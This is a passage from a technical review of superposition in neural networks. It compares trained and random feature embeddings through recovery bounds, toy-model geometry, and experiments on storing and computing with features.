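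Each feature is read with a readout vector, which may differ from the feature's direction. The reading must be within a fixed ε of the true value for every input with at most k active features of size at most 1. For n features, random directions suffice when the number of dimensions d is of order k² log n, and every embedding needs d of order at least (k²/log k) log(n/k). The requirement is therefore roughly quadratic in k, while ℓ₁ minimisation needs a number of dimensions only linear in k. Shi and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of decoder.

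The upper bound uses the tied readout. If the coherence is μ, each active feature changes another feature's reading by at most μ, so k active features change it by at most kμ. This change stays below ε if μ is below ε/k. Random directions have a coherence of order √(ln n / d), and substituting this gives a requirement on d that is quadratic in k. A typical random set of 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of about 0.094, so for ε = 1/2 this argument works for up to five active features. For an optimised set with a coherence of 0.025, it works for up to 19.

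The lower bound has to cover all possible readouts. Consider the n-by-n table whose entry (i, j) is rᵢ · wⱼ, the amount by which feature j at value 1 changes the reading of feature i. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some row i has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these have the same sign. Activating those k features moves the reading of feature i by more than ε although feature i is inactive, so the readout fails.
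2. Alon's theorem on nearly orthogonal directions also applies to tables like this one. If d is too small, any group of n/(4k+1) features includes a pair with an entry larger than ε/k.
3. Draw a graph with the features as points and a line between each such pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, implies that a graph with a line in every group of this size has many lines overall. Here there are enough for an average of 2k large entries per row.
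4. Some row therefore has at least 2k large entries, which the first step ruled out.

A bias and an activation function do not help much. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the readout only has to put active features above a threshold and inactive ones at or below it. If we scale the readings so that each feature changes its own by 1, the threshold must be below 1, because a feature active alone has to exceed it. If 2k other features each change the reading by more than 1/k, then k of them can push it above 1 or pull it below −1. Garg and colleagues get the same lower bound from this counting argument. A bias only moves the threshold, and an increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so the bound also covers the threshold readout. For large k, a single layer therefore can't match ℓ₁ minimisation on every input.

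These results describe growth rates and can't be used to rank particular embeddings. The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, and its proof requires ε to exceed √5 · k^(3/2)/√n. With n = 32,000 features and ε = 1/2, that condition holds only for k ≤ 11 active features.

Garg and colleagues also show that linear access doesn't require small overlaps between the feature directions. A simplified version of their construction starts from nearly orthogonal directions and adds two new perpendicular axes. Every feature vector gets an extra component of length 3 along the first new axis, and every readout vector gets one along the second. The inner products between readouts and features don't change, so recovery is as good as before. But once the feature vectors are scaled to length 1, any two of them overlap by about 0.9. The construction needs long vectors, because if all feature and readout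 vectors have lengths close to 1 and ε is small, the feature directions have to be nearly orthogonal. Overlaps measured in a trained network are therefore a reliable guide to recovery only if the readout is tied or nearly tied.

### Typical inputs

In the worst case, the active features all interfere with the same reading in the same direction, so the interference grows in proportion to the number of active features, k. Usually some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. For random directions, each overlap has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so k active features at value 1 produce interference of about √(k/d).

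Vompa turned this into a guarantee. Fix which k features are active, with values of at most 1, and then draw the directions at random. The exponential-moment argument that bounds a single overlap also bounds the sum, with k/d in place of 1/d. The chance that a given reading is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). A union bound over all n readings gives a failure probability of at most δ if

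d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The required number of dimensions is now linear in k. For ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 38 active features out of 32,000. The theorem fixes the input and varies the embedding, but averaging over inputs shows that a random W fails, on average, on at most a tenth of them.

The guarantee depends strongly on the size of the active features. To separate active features from inactive ones, ε can be at most half the smallest active value. Because k is proportional to ε², lowering that value from 1 to 1/2 while other features remain active at 1 reduces the guaranteed number from 38 to 9. When there is no noise, the guarantee for ℓ₁ minimisation does not depend on feature size.

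Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 random trials for each combination of settings, which went up to 24 active features, 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. A normal approximation to the interference, which is less conservative than the formula above, predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the readings for features of value 1 and random directions, where W is Gaussian and its columns have average squared length 1. Up to small corrections, an inactive feature's reading is normal with mean 0 and variance k/d, and an active feature's reading is normal with mean 1 and nearly the same variance. Recovery succeeds if all n−k inactive readings are below the threshold and all k active readings are above it.

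The best threshold is not 1/2. With 32,000 features, tens of thousands of inactive readings could rise too high, but only a few dozen active ones could fall too low. It pays to raise the threshold. Applied to single features, Li and colleagues' theory gives a requirement of about 8k ln n dimensions for a threshold of 1/2. For the best threshold it is

d ≈ k(√(2 ln n) + √(2 ln k))²

which approaches 2k ln n when ln k is much smaller than ln n. At 32,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the exact distribution gives a success rate of 90 per cent for about 50 active features with a threshold of 1/2, and for about 65 with the best threshold, near 0.59. The directions are equally random in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from fitting the bias.

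Ivanitskiy and colleagues have a guarantee for a fixed W, which may be random or learned. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has the value 1. The bias subtracts the average interference and puts the threshold halfway between 0 and 1. For a unit-length tight frame with coherence μ, the readout identifies all active features with probability at least 1−δ if the expected number of them satisfies

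k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

If the coherence is much smaller than 1/ln n, this allows k of order d/log n, the same growth that Vompa found for random directions.

Suppose a tight frame of 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions had the lowest conceivable coherence, 0.0146. At a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the formula would guarantee 28 active features. It guarantees none for random directions, because their coherence of 0.094 makes the bracket negative, but Vompa's theorem guarantees 38 for them at the same failure rate. The published guarantee is therefore higher for random directions than for an ideal frame. This difference must come from the proofs, because the frame has less interference on average. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use an inequality that allows for the largest overlap in the set, even though one large overlap rarely matters on a typical input.

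### Every combination of active features

For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact and easily computed criterion. Let all features have the value 0 or 1 and all directions have length one. The reading of an inactive feature i is highest when the k features with the most positive overlaps are active. If feature i is active, its reading is lowest when the k−1 features with the most negative overlaps are active too. A bias can separate the two cases if and only if the first reading is below the second, or in other words if

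(sum of the k most positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of the k−1 most negative overlaps) < 1

A threshold readout handles every input with up to k active features if this holds for every feature i.

An example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions shows how conservative this criterion is. The directions form an equiangular tight frame, so every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an inactive reading is at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7, so any threshold between those values works. With four, an inactive reading can reach 4/7 and an active one can fall to 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate them. The worst-case limit is therefore three active features. However, Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with an input to this same frame that has six, and a threshold of 6/7 identifies all of them.

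A simpler quantity, k′, bounds the limit for larger sets. It is the largest number for which every feature's k′−1 largest absolute overlaps add up to less than 1. Ignoring the signs of the overlaps changes the limit by at most a factor of two, so the true limit k lies between k′/2, rounded down, and k′.

For a matrix W of independent standard Gaussian entries with n ≥ d ≥ 100, they prove that with probability at least 90 per cent

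½√(d/ln(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5d)

with the left side rounded down and the right side rounded up. For an equiangular tight frame with more than d+1 directions, k′ is exactly the reciprocal of the coherence, rounded up, and k is half of that, rounded down. The proven lower bound for random directions is thus of order √(d/log n), and the exact value for frames is of order √d.

With 32,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, k′ is between 6 and 215 for the Gaussian matrix, and the recovery limit k is between 3 and 215. The frame has a coherence of 1/68.5, so its k′ is 69 and its recovery limit is 34. Both values fall within the Gaussian ranges, so the published bounds don't show which of the two allows more active features to be recovered.

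The frame is also hypothetical at these sizes. Unless n equals d+1 or 2d, a real equiangular tight frame can exist only if the reciprocal of its coherence is an odd integer, and here the reciprocal is 68.5. The value of 34 is therefore an idealized benchmark.

A rough, non-rigorous calculation narrows the Gaussian range by treating the overlaps of each feature as independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/64. The 15 largest absolute overlaps then add up to about 0.88 for a typical feature and nearly 1 for the most crowded of the 32,000 features. This puts k′ at about 15 or 16 and the recovery limit at 7 or 8, close to the bottom of the proven range.

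Directions that people can construct fall between random directions and an ideal frame. An optimised set with a coherence of about 0.025, as in Guha's simulations, satisfies the criterion as long as (2k−1) × 0.025 is below 1, which guarantees recovery of up to about 20 active features. Optimisation therefore more than doubles the number of active features that can be recovered in the worst case, and an ideal frame would more than quadruple it.

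### The room left for learning

On typical inputs, the advantage is far smaller because it depends on the squared overlaps. The variance of the interference is k times the mean-square overlap. An ideal tight frame has a mean-square overlap 13 per cent lower than that of random directions, so it allows about 15 per cent more active features at the same error rate. The table gives estimates of how many active features a tied readout with a threshold can identify. The first two rows are for a success rate of 90 per cent.

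| Inputs and threshold | Random directions | Ideal frame |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, threshold of 1/2 | about 50 | about 57 |
| Typical, best threshold | about 65 | about 75 |
| Every combination, best threshold for each feature | 7 or 8 | 34 |

Fitting the threshold to random directions raises the number of recoverable active features from 50 to 65, a bigger gain than replacing the directions with ideal ones. A comparison that does not refit the random embedding's bias could therefore be off by more than the effect it is meant to measure.

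Even the 15 per cent depends on the tied readout. Borobia and colleagues calculated the best linear readout for a given W. For feature i, the readout vector that has an inner product of 1 with wᵢ and the least total squared interference from the other features leaves an interference of

1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

The n values of hᵢ always add up to d. The average interference is lowest, and meets the Welch bound, when they all equal d/n. Random directions come very close to this because they are spread evenly through the space, which gives all features nearly the same hᵢ. In seven random sets, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions, the average squared interference exceeded the minimum by at most 0.05 per cent. If the linear readout and threshold are refitted, random directions should therefore support about as many active features as an ideal frame.

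Optimal directions have an advantage over random ones in the worst case, but that case almost never occurs when features are independent. With eight active features out of 32,000, the chance that they are the eight most harmful to a given feature is about 4 × 10⁻³². Even allowing for all 32,000 features, such an input would not appear in any realistic amount of data. This argument does not apply if harmful combinations occur regularly because the inputs are correlated.

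According to these results, learning can gain little by arranging the directions of independent, equally important features in thousands of dimensions. At eight features per dimension, the best arrangement allows a tied readout to recover about 15 per cent more active features than random directions do, and the best linear readout to recover almost no more. But at two features per dimension, a tied readout could recover up to about twice as many.

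The estimates also depend on having many dimensions, so that interference is a sum of many small terms. In two or three dimensions, a single active feature can produce a large error.

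## Trained and random embeddings in small models that store features

In models with a few dimensions, training arranges features in regular shapes that random directions almost never form, and it drops unimportant features that a random embedding would keep. In models with thousands of interchangeable features, the regular shapes disappear, and an embedding built by hand without any data has the same error as a trained one. In a direct comparison with 1,024 features, learned embeddings reduced the error by about a tenth relative to frozen random ones.

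### Linear readouts

Without a nonlinearity, packing in random directions is worse than dropping features. Suppose n independent features have mean zero and variance v, and a tied readout multiplies every reading by the same gain g. Let S be the sum of one feature's squared overlaps with all the others. The expected squared error for that feature is

(1−g)²v + g²Sv

The first term is the part of the feature that the gain removes, and the second is interference. The best gain is 1/(1+S), which leaves an error of vS/(1+S).

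For random directions, S averages (n−1)/d, so the error is v(n−1)/(n+d−1), or about vn/(n+d). In a tight frame of unit vectors, S is n/d − 1, and the error is v(n−d)/n. A network that gives d features their own perpendicular directions and drops the rest has the same average error, because each of the n−d dropped features has an error of v and the others have none. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the error is about 0.67v for random directions and 0.5v for the other two arrangements.

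Sparsity affects these errors only through v. In the toy model's data, each feature is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so v is p/3 − p²/4. Making the features rarer reduces all the errors in the same proportion, so random packing has the larger error at every sparsity.

No linear readout can have an average error below v(n−d)/n. Its output is Mx for some n-by-n matrix M of rank at most d, which sends at least n−d perpendicular input directions to zero, and each of those adds at least v to the total error. Random directions can also reach this limit if the readout can differ from Wᵀ. The best linear readout, Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹, makes M a projection onto d dimensions. The total error is then exactly v(n−d) for any W of rank d, so the average error doesn't depend on how the directions are arranged. The gap between 0.67v and 0.5v therefore comes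 from tying the readout to Wᵀ.

Storing more features than there are dimensions helps only when a nonlinearity removes interference. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features with values 0 or 1 stored in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. The best linear readout explains half the variance however rare the features are, in agreement with the formula. A ReLU decoder reads one feature from positive values of the stored number h and the other from negative values, so it fails only when both features are active. If each feature is active with probability p, the decoder explains 1 − p/(1−p) of the variance, which is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. Giving the whole dimension to one feature explains 50 per cent, so superposition is better when p is below a third.

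Random directions in one dimension are also +1 or −1, and two features get opposite directions in half of all draws and the same direction in the other half. When they share a direction, h is the same whichever feature is active, so the best the decoder can do is assign half of h to each. At p = 0.01, the total squared error is then 0.0099, about fifty times the 0.0002 for opposite directions.

### Shapes in the toy model

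In the original toy-model experiments, from 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five features of different importance in two dimensions, and found that the learned arrangement changed with sparsity. When the features were always active, the model gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions), and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. In models with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, superposition also increased with sparsity, beginning with the less important features. The linear comparison model, with d dimensions, kept the d most important features at every sparsity.

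A random embedding can't reproduce this progression, because only its refitted bias and gain would change with sparsity.

The antipodal pairs follow from the loss. When a single feature is active, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss because the ReLU removes them, but about half the overlaps between random directions are positive.

Training can avoid all positive overlaps for at most 2d features in d dimensions. The proof removes one direction and projects the others onto the space perpendicular to it. If no two of the original directions had a positive overlap, the projections don't either. At most one direction, the exact opposite of the removed one, projects to zero. Repeating this step removes one dimension and at most two features each time, which gives the limit of 2d. Only d mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs reach it. A fifth feature in the plane must overlap positively with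 another, which is why the pentagon requires a negative bias.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension is used by each feature alone. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as the squared length of wᵢ divided by the sum of all features' squared projections onto the direction of wᵢ, including feature i's own. For unit vectors this is 1/(1+S), so the linear error derived above equals v times one minus the dimensionality. A feature in an antipodal pair has dimensionality 1/2.

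They trained models with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. The average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range, and individual features clustered at a few fractions:

| Shape | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 3/8 |
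| Feature not stored | 0 |

The shapes occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an antipodal pair instead of sharing the space equally. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, whereas equal sharing would give every feature 3/5.

Random directions would not produce these clusters. For 60 random unit vectors in 30 dimensions, the expected dimensionality of each feature is about 0.34, and roughly two thirds of the features fall between 0.30 and 0.38. The dimensionalities add up to about 20, compared with 30 for 30 antipodal pairs. With eight features per dimension, however, random directions reach eight ninths of the possible total.

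Another of the toy model's results does not depend on learning. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, small changes to the input chosen to do the most damage became more than three times as harmful, and that the harm closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They built each attack along a row of WᵀW. An attack of length λ along row i changes the reading of feature i by λ√(1+S) before the ReLU. Since 1+S is n/d for a tight frame and about n/d + 1 for random directions, a random embedding would be slightly more vulnerable than an evenly spread one.

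The regular shapes are also partly due to how Elhage and colleagues selected their models. With two dimensions, gradient descent often stopped at a poor arrangement, so they fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a related model with ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 copies and showed the best. A fair random baseline for such a result is the best of the same number of random draws. They also suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

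### Dropping features

Choosing which features to store can matter far more than choosing how to arrange them. In the toy model with 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the five most important carry 83 per cent of the total importance. The table gives the share of importance-weighted variance that a linear readout leaves unexplained, calculated from the formulas above.

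| Embedding | Tied readout | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length for all 20 features | 79% | 75% |
| Random directions for the top five, none for the rest | 54% | 17% |
| Perpendicular directions for the top five, none for the rest | 17% | 17% |

The improvement from 75 to 17 per cent in the last column comes entirely from selecting the right features. Five random directions in five dimensions are almost never perpendicular, but they are linearly independent, which is enough for an untied readout. With a tied readout, making the directions perpendicular gives a large further improvement. Comparing only the first and last rows would make learned geometry appear responsible for an improvement that comes largely from selection.

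With a ReLU and sparse inputs, storing an extra feature adds less error, so there is less reason to drop it. To study this trade-off, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity and also the importance of the second feature, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The second feature was not stored, shared the dimension as half of an antipodal pair, or had the dimension to itself. The best solution switched abruptly between these outcomes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiment, found another solution when the features were both important and often active. In it, both features pointed in the same direction, an arrangement that works badly for rare features.

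*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the toy model with a separate activation probability for each feature. If the model stores at most d features at the loss minimum, they can all be perpendicular. If it stores more than d but fewer than n, the stored features overlap and the rest have columns of length near zero, so superposition and selection often occur in the same model.

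Even equally important features can go unstored. When the 400-feature models settled at half a dimension per stored feature, their 30 dimensions held about 60 features and represented the other 340 weakly or not at all. Nothing in the data distinguished those 60 from the rest. A random embedding with equal column lengths would have stored all 400 weakly. Elhage and colleagues identify this selective storage as a difference from compressed sensing, which needs an embedding that preserves all sparse inputs. The toy model often leaves out some features, which makes the others easier to recover.

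### Large models with interchangeable features

The special shapes are less pronounced in larger models. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained the toy model with up to 8,192 features, all equally important and equally likely to be active. They left the readout matrix untied from the embedding and trained each model until the loss stopped falling.

They then examined the product of the two matrices, an n-by-n table whose entry (i, j) is the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i. In a model with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The other entries were much smaller, averaged about zero and looked like noise. A feature active alone at value u therefore has an output of 1.29u − 0.18, or zero if u is below about 0.14.

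As n grew from 128 to 8,192, the differences between features shrank. The diagonal entries, the biases and the total interference in each row all became nearly uniform. Cowsik and colleagues also checked whether a few large entries dominated a row, by computing

Λ = (sum of the cubed absolute entries) / (sum of the squared entries)^(3/2)

over each row's off-diagonal entries and taking the largest result. For a feature in an antipodal pair, Λ is 1, because a single entry accounts for all the interference. For n independent normal entries it is about 1.6/√n, or 0.018 at n = 8,192. In the trained models, the measure fell towards zero as n increased, so the interference came from many small overlaps and approached a bell curve.

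The error then depends on only three numbers: the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the standard deviation σ of the interference. Individual weights matter only through these. Training can set the diagonal and the bias freely, but if the diagonal is scaled to 1, the rank limit gives

σ² ≥ v(n/d − 1)

averaged over the features. This is the Welch bound again, extended to readouts that differ from the embedding, and only a tight frame with a tied readout reaches it.

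To test this account, Cowsik and colleagues built such an embedding by hand. They picked d of the n rows of a Hadamard matrix at random and used the columns of the resulting d-by-n block, scaled to length one, as the feature directions. These directions were chosen without data, and they form an exact tight frame because the rows are perpendicular. After they tuned the shared diagonal entry and bias numerically, the loss matched that of the trained models at every compression ratio they plotted. The table of overlaps for the hand-built embedding has an intricate pattern, like a Persian rug, which has no effect on the loss.

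The matching loss is strong evidence that these trained models gained nothing from choosing where to place individual features. The hand-built directions are spread perfectly evenly, so they aren't quite a random baseline, and Cowsik and colleagues report no run with independent random directions. With a tied readout, the interference variance of independent random directions would exceed the minimum by a factor of (n−1)/(n−d), or about 1.11 at ten features per dimension. A separately trained readout, like the one in these models, should remove most of that excess.

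The theory also gives the growth rate of the loss. While d/n is far below p, interference overwhelms the signal and the loss per feature stays near p/3. Once d/n is well above p, the loss falls to the order of p²n/d, up to logarithmic factors, because interference adds noise with a variance of about pn/(3d) to the value of every active feature, even if the decoder knows exactly which features are active. Replacing the ReLU with another function applied to each output, or with a rule that keeps only some outputs, reduces the loss by at most a constant factor. Random directions have the same growth rate, because at two or more features per dimension their interference variance is at most about twice the minimum.

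The matching loss shows only that training did as well as the best arrangement that treats all features alike. An unequal arrangement can sometimes do better. With 30 dimensions for every 400 features and p = 0.1, the formula of Cowsik and colleagues gives the best symmetric model a squared error of about 0.0278 per feature. Storing 60 features in antipodal pairs and always outputting the average value for the other 340 gives 0.0265. This may explain why Elhage and colleagues found so many antipodal pairs at this ratio. It would also fit the finding by Cowsik and colleagues that their 128-feature models were least uniform where p and d/n were both small.

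### A frozen random embedding

Few researchers have directly compared learned and random embeddings. When Edmonds wrote his 2024 note on random vectors, he was still looking for co-authors to run experiments. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) started with Gaussian random embeddings but added trained ones, partly because compressed-sensing theory guarantees recovery from random embeddings without supplying a practical decoder. Its trained version learns the embedding and a matching decoder together. This is a convenient way to get a decoder, but one can also train a decoder for a fixed random embedding.

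Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, did this with 1,024 features. Their model is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀBWx + b)

where the columns of W are random unit vectors that never change. Training adjusts only the d-by-d matrix B and the bias b. The frequency of the features falls as a power of their rank, with one feature active per input on average. The task is to reproduce the features, in some runs with smaller target values for the rarer ones.

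The comparison model had 1,024 dimensions, no superposition and no ReLU. It learned the features one after another, from the most to the least common, because gradient descent fits frequent features faster. The loss fell as a power law in training time, with an exponent that depended on the feature frequencies. If frequency falls as rank to the power −1.1 and all targets have full size, the exponent is only about 0.09.

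With the frozen random embedding in 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, the exponent was close to 1 in the middle of training, regardless of the feature frequencies and target sizes. All features improved together. Chen and colleagues attribute this to each of the d dimensions receiving a blend of common and rare features, which gives every part of B a similar training signal. Their linear theory explains the uniform speed, but they have no explanation for the exponent of 1, which appears only with the ReLU and bias.

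Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the embedding W trained as well, using a frequency exponent of 1.1 and full-size targets. The fitted training exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The learned embedding had a lower loss, but the difference was on the order of 0.001, compared with a loss on the order of 0.01. They conclude that random embeddings are near-optimal for the rate of improvement in mid-training.

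This small gain includes any benefit from selecting features. The 128 most common features produce about 79 per cent of all activations in these data, so a learned embedding had an obvious way to improve on equal treatment by favouring them. Training W also raises the number of trained weights about seventeenfold at 128 dimensions and fivefold at 512, counting the embedding and readout separately as Chen and colleagues do.

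The frozen model still learns through B. If B is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, then WᵀBW is what a tied readout would give for the embedding B^(1/2)W. Training B can therefore stretch and rotate the whole set of random directions, and in particular even out their spread into a tight frame, but it can't move one feature independently of the rest. The experiment measures the value of being able to move features independently, and a model with no B might fall further behind.

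The comparison also covers only the middle of training. Chen and colleagues expect a learned embedding to reach a lower final loss, because it can align the d dimensions with the most variable parts of the data. They do not establish how much structured or learned embeddings could gain late in training.

With the frozen embedding alone, they measured the final loss, which fell as d^−1.30 between 32 and 512 dimensions. They describe this as close to the scaling in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), whose toy models learn their embeddings. A loss that falls steadily with width therefore doesn't show that training has arranged the feature directions.

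### The effect of size

Small models exaggerate the advantage of learning partly because they have few overlaps to average over. In the one-dimensional example, every pair of directions has a squared overlap of 1, so a measure based on squares would show no difference between trained and random embeddings. The fiftyfold difference in error comes entirely from the sign of a single overlap. In two dimensions, the overlap of random directions has a standard deviation of 0.71, and one badly placed neighbour can ruin a feature. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, and a feature's interference is the sum of many small terms with varying signs.

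The same effect appears in a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour. With five random directions in the plane, the nearest neighbour is 36 degrees away on average, and at that angle the overlap is 0.81. In the pentagon, it is always 72 degrees away, with an overlap of 0.31. If a bias has to cancel this overlap when the neighbour is active at value 1, a feature active alone produces output only if its value exceeds 0.81 with the random directions or 0.31 in the pentagon. For 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average overlap with the nearest neighbour is about 0.067 for random directions and at most about 0.025 for optimised ones. The ratio is similar, but in the large model either bias leaves most of the signal intact.

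*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives an extreme case, in which n features are placed evenly around a circle in two dimensions. If exactly one feature is active, always at value 1, a ReLU readout can recover it for any n, provided the vectors are long enough and the bias is negative enough. Before the ReLU, the active feature's reading must be 1 and its neighbours' readings must be zero or below, so the squared length must be at least 1/(1 − cos(360°/n)). For 100 features this is about 507, with a bias of about −506. If the 100 points are placed at random instead, the closest two are typically a hundred times closer together than evenly spaced neighbours, and separating them with vectors of equal length would take a squared length of about five million. Placement matters this much because the readout has only two numbers from which to distinguish 100 features.

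The number of features per dimension also matters. Many of the toy model's best-known shapes have between 1.5 and 2.5 features per dimension. At two per dimension, training can remove every positive overlap and halve the mean-square overlap relative to random directions. Both advantages depend on the ratio n/d, so they would persist in a wide model that stored only two features per dimension. At eight per dimension, most features can't avoid positive overlaps, and training can reduce the mean-square overlap only slightly.

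Steep importance curves add to the impression. When importance falls by 30 per cent from each feature to the next, as in the 20-feature model, a trained embedding can leave out most features with little increase in loss, while a random one uses most of its capacity on them. The size of this effect at scale depends on how unequal the features of real data are, not on the number of dimensions. In the 1,024-feature experiment, training the embedding changed the mid-training loss by only about a tenth, even though feature frequencies were also very unequal.

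## Trained and random embeddings in small models that compute with features

In small models that compute functions of their features, random weights can do much of what we might attribute to training. A random layer with the right readout can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. In the best-known trained model that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, the apparent gain came from overlaps in a random embedding. A later model, trained with a different loss function, probably does compute more functions than it has neurons, and its loss is about half that of networks built from random codes.

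### Storage and computation

A layer stores features if a readout can recover them from its activation vector. It computes if it makes available functions of the features that a linear readout could not have obtained from its input. One such function is the AND of two features, which is 1 only if both are 1. A linear readout that gives 0 when either feature is active alone must also give 0 when both are active, so computing an AND requires a nonlinearity. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than the layer has neurons.

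The toy model of Elhage and colleagues just has to return its own inputs, so its success shows only that it can store features. The limit on computing with features is much stricter. Random directions in d dimensions can store a number of features exponential in d, but Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing n features takes at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons and n log n weights. This holds for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations. The two bounds are consistent because a layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights. Known constructions come close to these bounds, but people designed them by hand, as Shi and colleagues note.

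For a model that only stores features, it is enough to replace the feature directions with random ones and refit the readout. For a model that computes with features, the baseline must be a whole network, because the comparison has to cover what the neurons do with those directions. This network can have random weights into its neurons and a fitted readout, or it can be built by hand instead of trained.

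### Pairwise ANDs from a random layer

A single neuron with output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can compute the AND of two features. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 4,950 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a random layer of ReLU neurons, with no biases and independent Gaussian weights, can do this with far fewer. For n features, if the number of neurons exceeds 1/ε² times a power of log n, then with overwhelming probability every pair has a readout vector that gives its AND to within ε.

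The readout for a pair of features adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of the others. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active. If only one feature is active, the same-sign and opposite-sign neurons both average 0.40, so the readout is zero. If both are active, the same-sign neurons average 0.80, because their two weights reinforce each other, and the opposite-sign neurons average 0.33. Rescaling the difference of 0.47 to 1 gives the AND. Random variation among the neurons leaves an error that shrinks as 1/√d and is roughly 0.1 for 1,000 neurons.

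The theorem requires the features to be 0 or 1 and the number of active features, k, to stay fixed while n grows. It also assumes that each feature has its own input to the layer. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no figure for a layer of a particular size.

A second theorem covers features that already share dimensions, as features with random directions would. It requires that the directions overlap little, that linear readouts recover the features with small error, and that all activation vectors have nearly the same length. The last condition matters because the signal weakens as more features become active. With ten active features, the difference between the two groups of neurons is only about a third as large as with two, so no single scaling of the readout works for both. Hänni and colleagues can drop this condition by adding two layers that equalise the lengths.

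The random layer needs fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's limit seems to allow because it does not select which ANDs to compute. That choice is in the readout vectors, one for each pair, and the theorem does not count their weights. A network that uses particular ANDs still has to find and store the right readouts. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a linear probe, a readout that researchers fit to detect some property, may find a combination of features in a layer even though the network never uses it.

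In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the same task, typically with 100 features, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. After training, the weights into each neuron took only two values. Typically about three quarters were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, with no discernible pattern in which inputs got which value. Newgas then froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, and the learned two-valued weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor. With ten or more active features, particularly when there were no more neurons than features, training sometimes left the first layer at its random starting values and changed only the readout.

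### The compressed-computation model

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a model that appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, as a test case for a method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each of the model's 100 inputs is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. The target for input xᵢ is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed embedding W gives each input a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions. The residual stream carries the resulting vector h = Wx unchanged past 50 ReLU neurons, which read h and add their output to it. The tied readout Wᵀ then converts the sum into 100 outputs.

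The baseline is a naive network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its expected squared error is ½∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better than this baseline and had learned something about every feature. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

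Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the random embedding. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original model. With 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, the embedding has no need for superposition, but its random directions still overlap by about 0.03. The tied readout turns those overlaps into interference, so the residual stream alone contributes WᵀWx to the output instead of x. To make the total correct, the neurons have to supply

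ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW

The mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed. The neurons therefore have to cancel interference as well as compute ReLUs.

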